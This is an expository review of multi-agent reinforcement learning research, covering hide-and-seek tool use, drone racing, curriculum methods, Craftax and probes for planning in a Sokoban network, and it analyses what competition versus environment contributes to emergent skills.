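If the red object would have stopped 10 centimetres from the green area without a tool, and a tool brings it to within 2 centimetres, the score is 0.8. Hide-and-seek gives no partial credit for a gap that is nearly closed.

Allen and colleagues contrast these few attempts with the thousands of years of simulated experience behind the hide-and-seek agents. The difference mainly reflects prior knowledge. The model has a built-in physics simulator and starts with a rule about which actions are worth considering, while the human players had spent their lives among real objects. OpenAI's agents started with random actions and had to learn both how objects move and what they are good for. The puzzles show that tool use needs neither an opponent nor a long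 sequence of lessons when the goal is clear and the solver already understands the physics.

In *Kinetix*, Matthews, Beukman and colleagues (2024) trained agents with no such knowledge. Their program generates tens of millions of two-dimensional tasks from circles, polygons, joints and thrusters. The agent controls all the motors and thrusters in a scene and must make a green shape touch a blue one without touching anything red. It receives a reward of +1 for success and −1 for touching red, plus a small reward whenever the green and blue shapes get closer.

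Most random tasks are either trivial or impossible, so the training method selects the useful ones. It lets the agent try many tasks, estimates its success rate p on each, and prefers those with a high value of

p(1 − p).

A task the agent solves half the time scores 0.25, one it solves nine times out of ten scores 0.09, and one it always or never solves scores 0. As the agent improves, the selection shifts to harder tasks. A program therefore provides the rising difficulty and variety that an opponent provides in self-play.

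Matthews and colleagues then tested the agents on human-designed levels that were not used in training. After 5 billion steps, agents trained on small scenes solved most of the small test levels on first encounter, and those trained on medium scenes solved some of the medium ones. Progress on the largest scenes was slow and uneven, perhaps because a larger share of the random tasks were unsolvable. When trained further on individual levels, the general agent solved some on which an agent trained from scratch made no progress.

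This is good evidence that agents can learn to control physical objects without an opponent, but less direct evidence about tool use. The agent in *Kinetix* operates whatever machinery the scene contains. It has no body of its own that picks up a separate object, so the usual definition of tool use is hard to apply.

The selection rule also differs from an opponent in that it avoids tasks that seem hopeless. After the hiders had locked the ramps away, the seekers played about 270 million games before they learned to surf. If a seeker gets into the hiders' fort once in 100,000 games, p(1 − p) is about 0.00001, or 1/25,000 of its maximum, and the rule would almost never select that task. The hiders kept locking the ramps away because it helped them win, so the seekers kept facing the same problem. This repetition may have been necessary for surfing. It is also possible that the seekers wasted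 most of those games and would have learned to surf sooner by practising in easier situations.

### Opponents frozen at successive phases

Another way to separate an opponent's presence from its learning is to save copies of it during self-play that no longer learn, then train new agents against each copy. *Accelerate Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* does this in a predator-prey game in which three slow predators chase a faster prey around two obstacles. The researchers saved the policies at nine points in training, from the start to 40 million samples, and trained new agents against the frozen copies for 200 million samples each.

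They did this to measure exploitability, roughly how much an opponent can gain by training specifically against a fixed policy. The game has no movable objects, so it can't show whether training against frozen opponents is enough to produce tool use. For hide-and-seek, the same researchers instead counted the samples needed to reach each phase. Neither they, Chen and colleagues, nor Baker and colleagues report training new seekers against frozen hiders from successive phases.

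Such an experiment could begin with hiders that build forts but don't yet protect the ramps. If new seekers learned to use ramps against them about as quickly as in self-play, that step wouldn't require the hiders to keep learning. A failure would be harder to interpret, because beginners facing expert fort builders would hardly ever see a hider and might not even learn to chase. The experiment should therefore compare beginners with seekers saved from the same phase, which can already chase and handle objects.

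Frozen hiders would also keep their weaknesses. If they sometimes left a second doorway open, new seekers could learn to look for it and do well without ever using a ramp. Hiders that kept learning would probably start closing that doorway, and the seekers would have to find another way in.

Box surfing may be the phase that depends least on the opponent continuing to learn. The hiders used the same basic defence throughout the long period before surfing appeared, so the seekers' problem stayed much the same. The hiders may have become better at carrying out that defence, however. Training the seekers from the start of that period against a frozen copy of the hiders would show whether the hiders' further learning made any difference.

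## What do other competitive physical environments show?

Hide-and-seek is one combination of world, opponents and reward, and the experiments on it often changed several of these at once. Other simulated contests vary them more selectively. Most have few or no loose objects, so they can show how competition affects movement, tactics or foraging, but they rarely let an agent discover a new use for an object.

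### Contests with one object or none

Researchers were making simulated bodies compete long before OpenAI's hide-and-seek project. In 1994 Karl Sims evolved virtual creatures that competed for a block, and in *Emergent Coordination Through Competition* (2019) Liu, Lever and colleagues trained agents to play simulated football. In both contests, the designers made the score depend on the object that the agents competed to control, whereas a hider's score depends only on who can see whom.

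In *Emergent Complexity via Multi-Agent Competition*, Bansal, Pachocki and colleagues (2017) trained a four-legged "ant" and a humanoid in one-against-one contests. In the four games, two agents race to opposite goals, a blocker tries to stop a runner, wrestlers try to knock each other down or push each other out of a ring, and a kicker tries to get a ball past a defender. The winner usually gets 1,000 points and the loser loses 1,000. The surroundings are simple, with flat ground, a ring or a goal, and a ball only in the kicking game. Even so, a runner learned to duck under a blocker's raised arm, a wrestler learned to step aside at the edge of the ring as its opponent charged, and a kicker learned to move quickly left and right before shooting.

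Bansal and colleagues conclude that competition can produce behaviour "far more complex than the environment itself". They do not measure the complexity of either, and their comparison leaves out the agents' bodies. Their humanoid has to coordinate 17 motors just to stay upright, which is hard even without an opponent, whereas a hide-and-seek agent moves by applying a force to itself.

Competition did not teach the agents to stand and walk, either. A beginner that falls over at once never wins, so the result of the contest gives it nothing to learn from. Bansal and colleagues therefore added a dense reward, meaning one that arrives at every step, for basic skills such as standing and moving forward. The agent's reward at each step was

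r = αs + (1 − α)R,

where s is the reward for basic skills and R is the result of the contest, which counts only at the last step. The weight α shrank to zero over roughly the first 10 to 15 per cent of training. Bansal and colleagues found this early help crucial.

Among the agents that kept the dense reward throughout, the wrestlers learned only to stand and move towards the centre of the ring, and the kicker carried the ball towards the goal instead of kicking it. This was the closest any of the four contests came to an unplanned use of an object, and it came more from how the reward was defined than from the opponent. The kicker earned dense reward for staying close to the ball and for bringing it close to the goal, and carrying does both. Defenders trained in the normal way stopped this kicker easily.

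The choice of training opponent strongly affected how often the agents won. Humanoid wrestlers that always trained against the newest version of their opponent won 25 per cent of their matches against wrestlers trained in other ways. Those that trained against versions drawn at random from the more recent half of training won 63 per cent. The ants did best when their opponents were drawn from the whole history, winning 50 per cent, compared with 34 per cent when they trained against the newest version alone. Training only against an opponent that keeps pace with the learner is therefore not always best, and including copies that have stopped learning can help.

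When the ball and the agents started in widely varying positions from the beginning of training, the kicker did not learn to kick. When nothing varied, it learned to kick only from the position it had practised. Bansal and colleagues got both skill and flexibility by increasing the variation gradually, so the agents here needed worlds that gradually became harder as well as an improving opponent.

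One of the wrestlers also had to stay upright, with no opponent, in simulated wind it had never encountered. In the weakest wind it stood for 372 steps on average, against 179 for an agent trained alone to walk. In the strongest, it stood for 123 steps and the walker for 95. The comparison favours the wrestler because wrestling trains an agent to resist pushes, while the walker had only practised moving forwards. An agent trained alone against random pushes would be a better control, and might do as well as the wrestler.

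*CompetEvo* (2024) combines Sims's evolving bodies with Bansal and colleagues' contests. Its agents compete in sumo and in a race to opposite goals, and the length and thickness of their limbs evolve during training. An agent's body can therefore adapt, as can its policy and its opponent, but neither contest gives the agents anything to pick up.

### Drones that race alone or in pairs

Drone racing comes closer to the experiment needed to resolve the dispute about causes, because a drone can learn the same course with or without a competitor. In *Agile Flight Emerges from Multi-Agent Competitive Racing*, Pasumarti, Bianchi and Loquercio (2025) varied the number of drones, the reward and the course. They trained policies in simulation and then flew them on real 32-gram drones.

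The drones race on two tracks. The lemniscate, a figure of eight, has five gates, one of which the drone crosses twice per lap. The complex track is larger, with six gates, and includes a split-S, in which the drone dives and doubles back. Each track also has a version with obstacles, placed so that a drone must first fly away from the next gate to reach it. The drones cannot sense obstacles, so the policy, which receives the drone's own position, has to learn during training where not to fly.

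The usual way to train a racing drone is to reward progress. If d is the distance to the next gate, the reward at each step is

(previous d) − (present d).

Pasumarti and colleagues call this dense reward prescriptive because it pulls the drone along the straight line to the gate. Their sparse alternative gives points only for passing gates and completing laps. A drone gets 10 points for passing a gate while leading and 5 while behind. It gets 50 for completing a lap in the lead and nothing for completing one behind. Both versions of the sparse policy also receive small penalties for crashes and violent turns.

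These two rewards and the two ways of training give four policies:

| | One drone | Two drones |
|---|---|---|
| **Dense reward** | Progress towards the next gate | Progress, plus a reward for gaining ground on the opponent |
| **Sparse reward** | Gates and laps | Gates and laps, with the leader getting more |

Pasumarti and colleagues first flew the two policies trained alone, without an opponent, in 50 simulated runs of three laps on each course.

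| Course | Dense: average lap | Dense: runs completed | Sparse: average lap | Sparse: runs completed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lemniscate | 4.76 s | 100% | 5.29 s | 100% |
| Lemniscate with obstacles | – | 0% | 5.72 s | 98% |
| Complex | 5.68 s | 98% | 6.42 s | 94% |
| Complex with obstacles | – | 0% | 10.08 s | 0% |

On the open tracks, drones trained with the dense reward flew laps 10 to 12 per cent quicker than those trained with the sparse reward, but they completed no laps when there were obstacles. Drones trained with the sparse reward coped with the two obstacles on the lemniscate track but completed only a few single laps on the complex track, which had four.

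The failure of the dense reward is a little surprising, because a detour barely changes the total reward. Suppose that a gate is 4 metres away, with an obstacle halfway, and that each metre of progress earns a point. A drone that goes round the obstacle might retreat by 1 metre and then advance by 5, for a total of −1 + 5 = 4 points. A straight flight on an open track would also earn 4 points, because the drone on the detour regains the point it lost by retreating, apart from a slight discount for the delay. But a drone that has never found the way round experiences only the loss of that first point, and it can keep the 2 points it has already collected by staying beside the obstacle, so the detour is hard to discover.

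### What the second drone added

The four policies then raced one another in simulation, 50 times per pair on each course. The sparse policy trained with a competitor had the highest average win rate, 91.17 per cent. Against the dense policy trained alone, the quickest solo policy on the open lemniscate, it won all 50 races on that course and 42 of 50 on the open complex track. Its weakest results on the lemniscate were 62 per cent against the sparse policy trained alone and 66 per cent against the dense policy trained in a pair. Pasumarti and colleagues attribute these results mainly to opponents that flew into it or behaved in ways it had not encountered in training.

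The average makes the policy look more dominant as a racer than it was. If it covers three opponents on four courses, the twelve results add up to 1,094 percentage points. The four just given account for 312 of those, so the other eight must average about 98 per cent. Six of the twelve pairings took place among obstacles, and in five of those the opponent used a policy that could not cope with the course, so finishing was enough to win. The high average is therefore good evidence that the policy could handle obstacles, but the closer results on the open lemniscate are better evidence of how well it raced.

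Training against a competitor helped only with the sparse reward. With that reward, the policy trained in a pair handled the complex track with obstacles, where the drone trained alone had not completed a run. With dense rewards, the policy trained in a pair often lost more races than the one trained alone, and it still failed among obstacles. Pasumarti and colleagues suspect that the two dense rewards, for progress and for gaining ground, were hard to balance.

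Two features of the design make it harder to attribute differences between the policies to the competitor itself. The dense pair got an extra reward that the lone dense drone did not, so the presence of a competitor is not the only difference between those two policies. The sparse policies use the same reward formula, but it creates different incentives when there is a second drone. A lap on either track has six gate passages. A drone that leads throughout gets 6 × 10 + 50 = 110 points, and one that trails throughout gets 6 × 5 = 30. A lone drone presumably always counts as leading, so a slow lap earns it the same 110 points as a fast one. Its only incentives to fly faster are the discount on later rewards and the limited length of an episode. In a race, a drone that is slightly too slow can earn 80 fewer points a lap.

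The second drone could therefore have helped by making speed more rewarding, by being an opponent that improved, or by creating more varied situations. Pasumarti and colleagues favour a broad version of the last explanation, that competitive pressure widens the range of behaviour a drone discovers. Researchers could test this by racing a lone drone against a "ghost", a recording of an earlier lap, and giving it the higher rewards only when it is ahead. If that drone also learned to get round the obstacles, the bonus for leading would be enough without an opponent that adapts. The pairs also had a small advantage because Pasumarti and colleagues kept only the more successful drone of each pair.

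The trained policy responded to its opponent during a race. On the complex track, it reached 9.9 metres per second against a working competitor and 8.7 after the competitor had crashed. At the last gate, its speed was 8.3 metres per second with the competitor still flying and 5.4 after a crash. This fits the scoring, since a crashed competitor can't take the lead. In one race with real drones, the leader took a wide line into a gate and forced the other drone into the frame, although the reward had no term for blocking.

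The advantage partly carried over to real flight. On the lemniscate, the sparse policy trained in a pair crashed less than the dense policy trained alone, and its average speed differed less between simulation and reality (by 0.43 metres per second, compared with 0.76). It was also the only policy to complete the real lemniscate with obstacles. But any two policies raced each other only three times on each real track. The two leading policies tied on average wins on the lemniscate, because the sparse one drew all three races against the dense policy trained in a pair. That dense policy flew so badly outside the simulator that it lost to every other policy, but its erratic flying twice brought down an opponent that was clearly ahead, whose training against a different kind of opponent had not prepared it for one that flew worse.

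### Obstacles against opponents

Geles, Bauersfeld and colleagues (2026) conclude in *Superhuman Safe and Agile Racing through Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* that obstacles are a minor challenge compared with moving competitors, whereas Pasumarti and colleagues' results make obstacles look like the hard part of racing. For this larger study, Geles and colleagues simulated 64,000 races with four drones each and classified every crash. With one exception, collisions with other drones far outnumbered collisions with gates and walls under every training method.

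The methods differed mainly in the company that a drone had during training:

| Training | Opponents during training | Average lap |
|---|---|---|
| Single drone | None | 4.93 s |
| Independent learning | Three drones learning at the same time | 5.02 s |
| Fictitious self-play | Earlier versions of the same policy | 5.06 s |
| League play | Earlier versions, plus fixed policies from single-drone and independent training | 4.96 s |

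The policy trained alone was the fastest and took the largest share of first places, so fast flight did not depend on competition. But it failed to finish most of its races. It cannot observe other drones, and four copies of it fly the same line, so the chance of a collision at the first gate was 85 per cent. The policy trained in league play was only 0.03 seconds a lap slower and had the highest completion rate.

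Policies trained alongside other drones were not necessarily safe when racing unfamiliar ones. Drones from the same independent training run had learned complementary racing lines and almost never collided. When Geles and colleagues made each of these policies race copies of itself, the completion rate dropped to about 60 per cent. Policies from fictitious self-play and league play managed about 90 per cent in four-drone races. League play did best in races with more drones, but its completion rate still fell to 56 per cent with eight. As in Bansal and colleagues' wrestling matches, training against a variety of old opponents worked better than training against a few current ones.

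The league policy raced Marvin Schaepper, a five-time Swiss champion, on a real course. It finished every one-on-one race, while he completed 53 per cent of the distance on average. He had always finished when flying alone. Against the policy, he usually fell behind, took growing risks to catch up and hit a gate. Those crashes would count as collisions with the surroundings even though pressure from an opponent led to them, so a count of what a drone hit is an imperfect measure of what made the race hard.

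The two racing studies conflict less than their conclusions suggest, because they use "obstacles" for different things. In Geles and colleagues' races, the obstacles were the gates and walls of a circuit that every policy had practised. Pasumarti and colleagues added barriers that blocked the direct route and caused most of their policies to fail. The number of competitors also differed, with three in one study and one in the other. If Geles and colleagues had put barriers between the gates, or Pasumarti and colleagues had added many more drones, the ranking of obstacles and competitors by difficulty might have been reversed. The crash counts also describe policies after training. Gates may cause few crashes because every policy has thoroughly learned to fly through them, so a low count does not show that gates were unimportant to what the policies learned.

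Drones hit gates more often than they hit one another in only one of Geles and colleagues' methods, which removed the part of the network that lets a policy deal with any number of competitors in any order. The circuit and the competition stayed the same. As with the restricted critic in hide-and-seek, the network's design determined which part of the task looked difficult.

### Choosing the world and the opponent together

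If the difficulty of a world depends on who else is in it, a training method that chooses worlds and opponents separately should miss some of the most instructive combinations. Samvelyan, Khan and colleagues (2023), in *MAESTRO*, test this idea. Their method looks for combinations with high regret, which is the difference between the best score that any policy could get and the score that the learner does get:

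regret = V(best policy) − V(learner).

High regret means the learner has much to gain. Nobody knows the best policy in advance, so the method has to estimate the regret.

Samvelyan and colleagues give a small example with three opponents and four worlds. The entries are the learner's regret.

| | World 1 | World 2 | World 3 | World 4 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Opponent A** | 0.6 | 0.1 | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.325 |
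| **Opponent B** | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.3 | 0.325 |
| **Opponent C** | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.35 |
| **Average** | 0.3 | 0.33 | 0.4 | 0.3 | |

World 3 has the highest average regret of any world, and opponent C has the highest of any opponent, but pairing them gives a regret of only 0.4. The learner has the most to gain against opponent A in world 1, where regret is 0.6, although neither has an especially high average. An open floor, for example, might be hardest when the opponent attacks directly, while winding corridors might be hardest when it lies in wait.

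The method keeps frozen copies of the learner from earlier in training and stores a separate list of difficult worlds for each. It usually selects the copy whose list contains the highest regret, though every other copy has a small chance of being selected, and then picks a world from the selected copy's list. Samvelyan and colleagues compared this method with six alternatives, which paired two ways of choosing worlds (at random or by regret) with three ways of choosing opponents (the current learner, all past copies equally, or past copies weighted by how hard they were to beat).

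The experiments used two games. In LaserTag, two agents on a grid with walls try to hit each other with a beam. In the other, two simulated cars race round a track, and the first car to reach a section gets twice as many points for it as the second. Agents were tested against opponents trained with the other methods, on 13 unseen LaserTag layouts and 21 unseen Formula 1 circuits. The joint method did best in both games. In the car races, choosing tracks by regret also beat choosing them at random, so part of the benefit came from the choice of track alone.

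The method chose different worlds as the opponents improved. In LaserTag, the density of walls kept rising, but the grids grew at first and then shrank. Once the frozen copies included skilled players, the learner gained less from a large maze, probably because the two agents spent much of the game looking for each other. In a small, crowded grid, they had to get around walls and deal with an opponent at the same time.

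Agents trained this way even beat specialists that had spent the same number of updates on the course used in the test. But every policy in the study trained against an opponent, so the result cannot show what varied worlds would do without one. The study also does not measure how complex the agents' behaviour became. LaserTag has walls to hide behind but no boxes to move, and the cars have no objects to handle. The thesis *Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds* (2025) presents the same method again and notes that, in a single fixed world, it reduces to a way of choosing opponents.

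### Larger worlds and larger populations

Another way to compare the two causes is to vary the size of the world and the number of agents in it. *The Emergence of Complex Behavior in Large-Scale Ecological Environments* (Bejjani, Van Amburg and colleagues, 2025) does this in a grid world with terrain and flowing water but no realistic body mechanics. The agents evolve but do not learn during their lives, and they receive no reward. An agent that collects enough water, energy and a raw material called biomass can produce a copy of itself with small random changes to its neural network, and an agent that runs out of supplies dies.

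In the beach world, agents that wander inland often die before they find their way back to the sea, and the biomass in their bodies stays on land. Over time this leaves less biomass in the sea and more on land. Bejjani and colleagues call it "mining" when a population can walk inland, eat and return to the water. They count mining as present when the biomass on land has dropped by at least 10 per cent from its peak. The table gives the results for agents with a compass, with four runs in each world.

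| Side of the world, in cells | Starting population | Runs with mining | Runs that died out |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,024 | 32,768 | 4 | 0 |
| 512 | 8,192 | 4 | 0 |
| 256 | 2,048 | 4 | 0 |
| 128 | 512 | 3 | 1 |
| 64 | 128 | 2 | 3 |

Mining appeared more reliably in larger worlds, but the starting population grew in proportion to the area, so either could explain the results in the table. Bejjani and colleagues therefore kept the world at 256 cells a side and varied only the starting population, from 128 to 8,192. This made no noticeable difference to how often mining appeared. Within 50,000 steps, the populations had grown or shrunk to similar sizes, because the world had enough food for only a limited number.

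Starting with more food did make mining more consistent, but it also raised the population. When one cell in 16 started with biomass, the population peaked at about 1,600 on average in the runs that survived. When every second cell did, it peaked at about 5,400. The comparison therefore does not separate the effect of more food from the effect of more agents, since a larger population has more mutated offspring, some of which may be better foragers. Capping the population in a large, food-rich world could test whether space and food help when the number of agents stays low.

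Bejjani and colleagues ruled out the simple explanation that a large world is just many small ones side by side. They compared 4 worlds of 512 cells a side with 64 worlds of 128 cells a side, keeping the total area, resources and starting population the same. Mining appeared in every large world but was unreliable in the small ones. World size also affected which networks could succeed. Populations with the smallest network always died out in the world of 256 cells a side but consistently mined in the world of 512.

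The largest effect came from the agents' senses. In a comparison of 192 runs, mining appeared about 6 times as often in worlds of 512 cells a side as in worlds of 128, and about 35 times as often in populations with a compass as in those without one. In an ocean world of 512 cells a side, agents that could see attacked others about a third as often as blind ones, but killed about twice as many per attack. They also moved less and ate more. Because sight helped them both find food and prey on their own kind, an improvement in sight cannot be attributed specifically to either ecological or social pressure.

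### Tables that other agents built

None of these contests involves much tool use. Craftax, a simple grid version of the computer game Minecraft, does, although it has no realistic physics either. Agents gather wood and stone, place crafting tables and furnaces, and make pickaxes and swords. Two 2025 studies put several agents into Craftax and rewarded the first time an agent reached each achievement on a list that included making tools. The incentive therefore does not have to come from competition, whereas in hide-and-seek it does.

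In *Multi-Agent Craftax* (Al Omari, Matthews and colleagues, 2025), agents did not become more capable as their number rose. The average return per agent fell, and each agent collected food, drink and stone less often. The fall was steeper when all agents shared rewards, which makes it harder to tell whose action earned a point, but it remained when each agent kept its own. The rest of the fall may be due to competition for the same resources, with additional agents making resources scarcer more than they created pressure to become more intelligent.

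Ye, Tao and Jaques (2025), in *An Efficient Open World Environment for Multi-Agent Social Learning*, tested competition more directly. Each of four agents gained a point for attacking another agent and lost half a point for being attacked. The agents reached fewer achievements than they did without attacks, which Ye and colleagues contrast with the idea that competition drives complex behaviour. But agents could earn points for attacking repeatedly and for each achievement only once per game, so the new reward gave them something easier to do than making tools. They also didn't have to build anything to attack, whereas agents in hide-and-seek need boxes to shut out an opponent.

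The clearest benefit of playing in a group came from the objects other agents left behind. Ye and colleagues recorded who placed each crafting table and who used it. Agents used their own tables less than 10 per cent of the time, whereas choosing at random among four agents' tables would give 25 per cent. An agent gets a point for placing its first table whether or not it needs one, and may then move on and use whichever table is nearest to its next task. Groups had similar overall scores to agents playing alone, but were more likely to reach difficult achievements such as placing a furnace and collecting coal.

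The agents did not seem to learn by watching. Ye and colleagues placed a new agent among trained experts, who averaged 15.8 achievements. The new agent reached 14.4 when it could see the experts and 15.4 when the program hid them, a difference within the variation between games. The hidden experts still placed tables that the new agent could use. The agents benefited from these changes to their surroundings and did not need to recognize that anyone had made them.

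A table that another agent placed is part of the physical environment, but it is there only because of that agent. The same is true of the ramps that hiders lock at the edge of the play area. Other agents can therefore make a task harder or easier through the objects they have moved, even when they are no longer present. An experiment that removes the agents but leaves their constructions in place would remove only part of their influence.

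## Did the agents gain general skills or planning?

The six phases show that the agents kept finding new strategies, but not that they became more capable in general. A hider that learns to lock its spare boxes may only have learned to counter one more threat. To measure ability outside the game, Baker and colleagues gave the trained agents five tasks they had never practised.

### Five tests outside the game

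The tasks are transfer tests, which check whether a trained agent's earlier learning helps when it trains further on a new task. Each task involves a single agent and uses the same actions, observations and kinds of objects as hide-and-seek.

| Test | What the agent has to do |
|---|---|
| Object counting | Stand still while six boxes each move left or right and disappear behind walls, then say much later how many went each way |
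| Lock and return | Find the only box among six rooms, lock it and go back to the starting point |
| Sequential lock | Lock four boxes in an order it has to discover, using ramps to get between three rooms that have no doors |
| Construction from blueprint | Put a box on each of one to four marked sites |
| Shelter construction | Surround a fixed cylinder, using three long boxes and five square ones |

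In the object counting test, unlike the others, Baker and colleagues froze the policy and trained only a small extra network to infer the number of boxes from the policy's short-term memory. The test therefore measures what that memory already holds. Even if the memory held nothing, always answering "three" would be right 31 per cent of the time, because 20 of the 64 equally likely outcomes put three boxes on each side.

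In the other four tests, the agents continued learning after the last layers of the policy and critic were reset to random values. They kept most of what they had learned but had to relearn the last step, turning internal signals into actions.

OpenAI compared the hide-and-seek agents with two baselines: networks that started from random parameters, and networks first trained with count-based curiosity, a reward for reaching rarely visited states. The hide-and-seek agents learned faster than both baselines and ended with a higher reward in lock and return, sequential lock and construction from blueprint. These three gains were small. In object counting, the hide-and-seek agents did slightly worse than the curiosity-trained networks. In shelter construction, they reached the same final reward as the randomly initialized networks but took slightly longer. OpenAI writes that hide-and-seek training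 "does not drastically improve performance or convergence time". Most of the comparisons used three runs, but the one for construction from blueprint used six because its results varied more.

The scoring of the tests may have kept the gains small, because all four tests with further training give partial credit. Both locking tests reward the agent for each bit of distance it covers towards its next target, and construction from blueprint gives a higher reward as boxes get closer to the sites. In shelter construction, 100 imaginary rays run from the edge of the room towards the cylinder, and the agent loses 0.001 points per time step for each ray that reaches the cylinder. A beginner that happens to push a box into the path of 12 rays scores 0.012 points more at every step from then on. Hide-and-seek gives no reward for a half-finished shelter, so experience of the game should matter most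 in tests that also give no reward for partial progress.

Even so, it is striking that closing gaps with boxes in hundreds of millions of games gave the hiders no advantage in shelter construction, where they had to close gaps round a cylinder. The test can detect earlier skill, because the curious agents that had learned to handle boxes better also did better at it. These more skilled agents did better in both locking tests too. In construction from blueprint, they started faster but were more likely to fail later.

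### Results by phase

Baker and colleagues also ran the tests on a policy saved from each of the six phases. If each new strategy had made the agents more capable, the scores should have risen from phase to phase.

Scores rose with each phase in only one test that the paper singles out. In this test, lock and return, the policy from phase 6 did 20 per cent better than the policy from phase 1. Baker and colleagues take this, together with the results for sequential lock, as evidence that the agents' memory improved. But the agents in later phases had also had more practice. They played more than 400 million games in randomly arranged rooms between the first forts and surf defence, and might have become better at finding their way back even without the new strategies. A fairer control would be an agent that played just as many games against opponents frozen in phase 1. If it did equally well,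 the new strategies would not be the reason for the gain.

Object counting gave almost the opposite result. The phase 1 policy did far better than both baselines and all the later policies, but the ability then disappeared. The unfavourable comparison with the curious agents therefore depends on when the policy was saved, since an early hide-and-seek agent would have easily outperformed them. The ability may have declined because running and chasing reward an agent for keeping track of things that move behind walls. Once hiders lock boxes and sit in shelters, far fewer of the things that matter are moving, and training may put the agent's limited memory to other uses. Baker and colleagues suggest only that counting depends on something not closely related to navigation or tool use. Among their curious agents, too, those that handled boxes better were worse at counting.

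In the two construction tests, performance depended little on which phase a policy came from. The policy from phase 1, when agents only ran and chased, did about as well as the policies that could build forts, fetch ramps and surf. This is the strongest evidence against reading the phases as steps up in ability, because construction is what agents seem to learn in the later phases.

### More hiders, ramps and boxes

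A less demanding test of generality is to keep the same game but add more players or objects. Baker and colleagues did this without further training. They raised the number of hiders from at most 3 to between 4 and 6, ramps from 2 to 3 or 4, and boxes beyond the usual maximum of 9. The hiders' reward fell only gradually with more hiders or ramps. It was very stable with more boxes, though it still declined slowly.

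Some of that decline would occur even if the agents lost no skill, because every hider has to be out of sight for the team to score. If each hider stays hidden 98 per cent of the time, independently of the others, three hiders are all hidden on 0.98³, or 94 per cent, of the scored steps, for a total of about +127 points over the 144 steps. Six are all hidden on 0.98⁶, or 89 per cent, for about +111. Hiders who share one shelter are not independent, but the example shows that scores can decline gently without any loss of ability.

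The measure also has a weakness, because the seekers face unfamiliar numbers of objects too. If both teams played worse by the same amount, the hiders' reward would barely change. Testing the hiders in crowded games against seekers trained for those games would show how well each side copes.

The network's design also makes this kind of generalization easier. It applies one formula to every box and averages the results, so a tenth box needs no new parameters. The agents evidently did not memorize particular numbers of objects. But they were still using the same boxes and locks to hide from seekers, whereas the transfer tests kept the objects and removed the reason for handling them.

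### Entangled skills or responses to one game?

Baker and colleagues explain the mixed results by saying that the agents' skills are "entangled". On this account, a hider can place boxes skilfully, but its network mixes the calculations that steer a box into a doorway with those that deal with seekers, team-mates and time, so there is no separate skill that further training could attach to a new goal. The researchers conjecture that hide-and-seek helped on tasks where an agent could reuse its representation of its surroundings, such as its own position and what lies behind a wall, and did not help where it would have had to reuse a skill. OpenAI maintains that the agents have a latent skill for moving objects precisely but cannot use it in other contexts after a small amount of further training.

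A rival explanation is that the agents never learned a general skill, only responses that work in the situations hide-and-seek produces, such as pulling the nearest long box into a gap while the seekers are still immobile. Watching a hider build a neat fort can't show which explanation is right, because we would expect to see that under both.

The rival explanation is plausible because hide-and-seek agents receive the time left in the preparation phase as an input, and the tests set this number to zero throughout. In the game, zero means that the seekers are free to move and a competent hider has finished building. If the policy learned to build during the preparation phase and sit still afterwards, this input would have prompted it to sit still during the tests.

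Researchers could easily check this by repeating shelter construction with the clock running, then adding an immobile seeker, then letting the agent stand where the cylinder is. If the hider built well with all these cues and stopped as soon as one was removed, its building would be a response to the game. If it built badly even with the cues but learned quickly when researchers froze part of its network, entanglement would be the better explanation. The two accounts overlap, since a skill that works only in the presence of a seeker is both entangled and specific. But only the entanglement account predicts that better training methods could release a hidden skill, because on the other account there is no such skill.

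### Foresight or routine?

A hider that builds a shelter while the seekers cannot move appears to be thinking ahead, because it spends 96 steps on work that earns no points until later. If it does this by comparing possible courses of action, it might be a mesa-optimizer, which is a trained model that itself searches for options that score well on an internal objective.

But the agents could build a shelter through conditional responses, without any search. Because the critic passes credit back to the early steps, training can produce a large set of these responses, such as going to a nearby loose box when there is an open doorway ahead, and pulling a box towards the gap when holding one. Each response leads to the next, so an agent can build the shelter without ever representing the finished one. The layout changes from game to game, which rules out one fixed series of movements, but conditional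 responses can cope with new layouts.

In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) give a definition that distinguishes planning from general skills. An agent plans if it forms plans, evaluates them by predicting their consequences, and lets them influence what it does. Like the agents in that paper, the hide-and-seek agents are model-free, meaning they have no built-in model for predicting what their actions will lead to, so any planning would have to be learned by their networks.

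### Plans inside a Sokoban network

Bush and colleagues looked for such plans in a network that plays Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes four boxes onto four targets in a small grid with walls. The player can't pull boxes, so one careless push can make the puzzle unsolvable. The network had trained for 250 million steps. It has three layers of memory, each with 32 numbers for every square of the grid, and it runs its calculation three times before each move.

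The researchers first trained probes, simple classifiers that read a particular fact from a network's internal numbers. For every square, one probe predicted whether a box would later leave it and in which direction, and another predicted whether the player would next step onto it and from which side. A control probe received only the visible board. The probes with access to the network's memory did far better, so the memory holds information about future moves that a simple classifier cannot get from the board.

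The predictions, combined across the whole grid, usually form connected routes from boxes to targets. Bush and colleagues saw the network extend these routes forwards from the boxes and backwards from the targets, several at a time. In some examples it starts with an obvious route, then replaces it when the route turns out to be blocked. The predictions became more accurate when the researchers made the player stand still for its first five moves, which gave the network 15 more rounds of calculation.

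A network could hold a forecast of its own behaviour without using it, so the researchers also changed the plans. For each possible prediction about a square, the probe had learned a direction w in the space of 32 numbers. They added it to the network's state g for that square:

new g = g + w.

They did this in puzzles with a short and a long way to the same result, and tried to make the network take the long way, which it normally avoids. The table shows how often it took the long way, both in these attempts and in attempts that used random directions of similar size.

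| Layer changed | Player's route: learned direction | Player's route: random | Box's route: learned direction | Box's route: random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94.6% | 33.7% | 56.2% | 31.5% |
| 2 | 90.1% | 29.8% | 72.7% | 30.9% |
| 3 | 98.8% | 27.8% | 80.6% | 4.1% |

The random directions sometimes worked too, and their success varied widely between attempts. The learned directions were still clearly better in every layer, and best in the last one. This is strong evidence that the plans affect behaviour. The evidence that the network evaluates plans is weaker, because it is mainly examples of routes that changed for the better.

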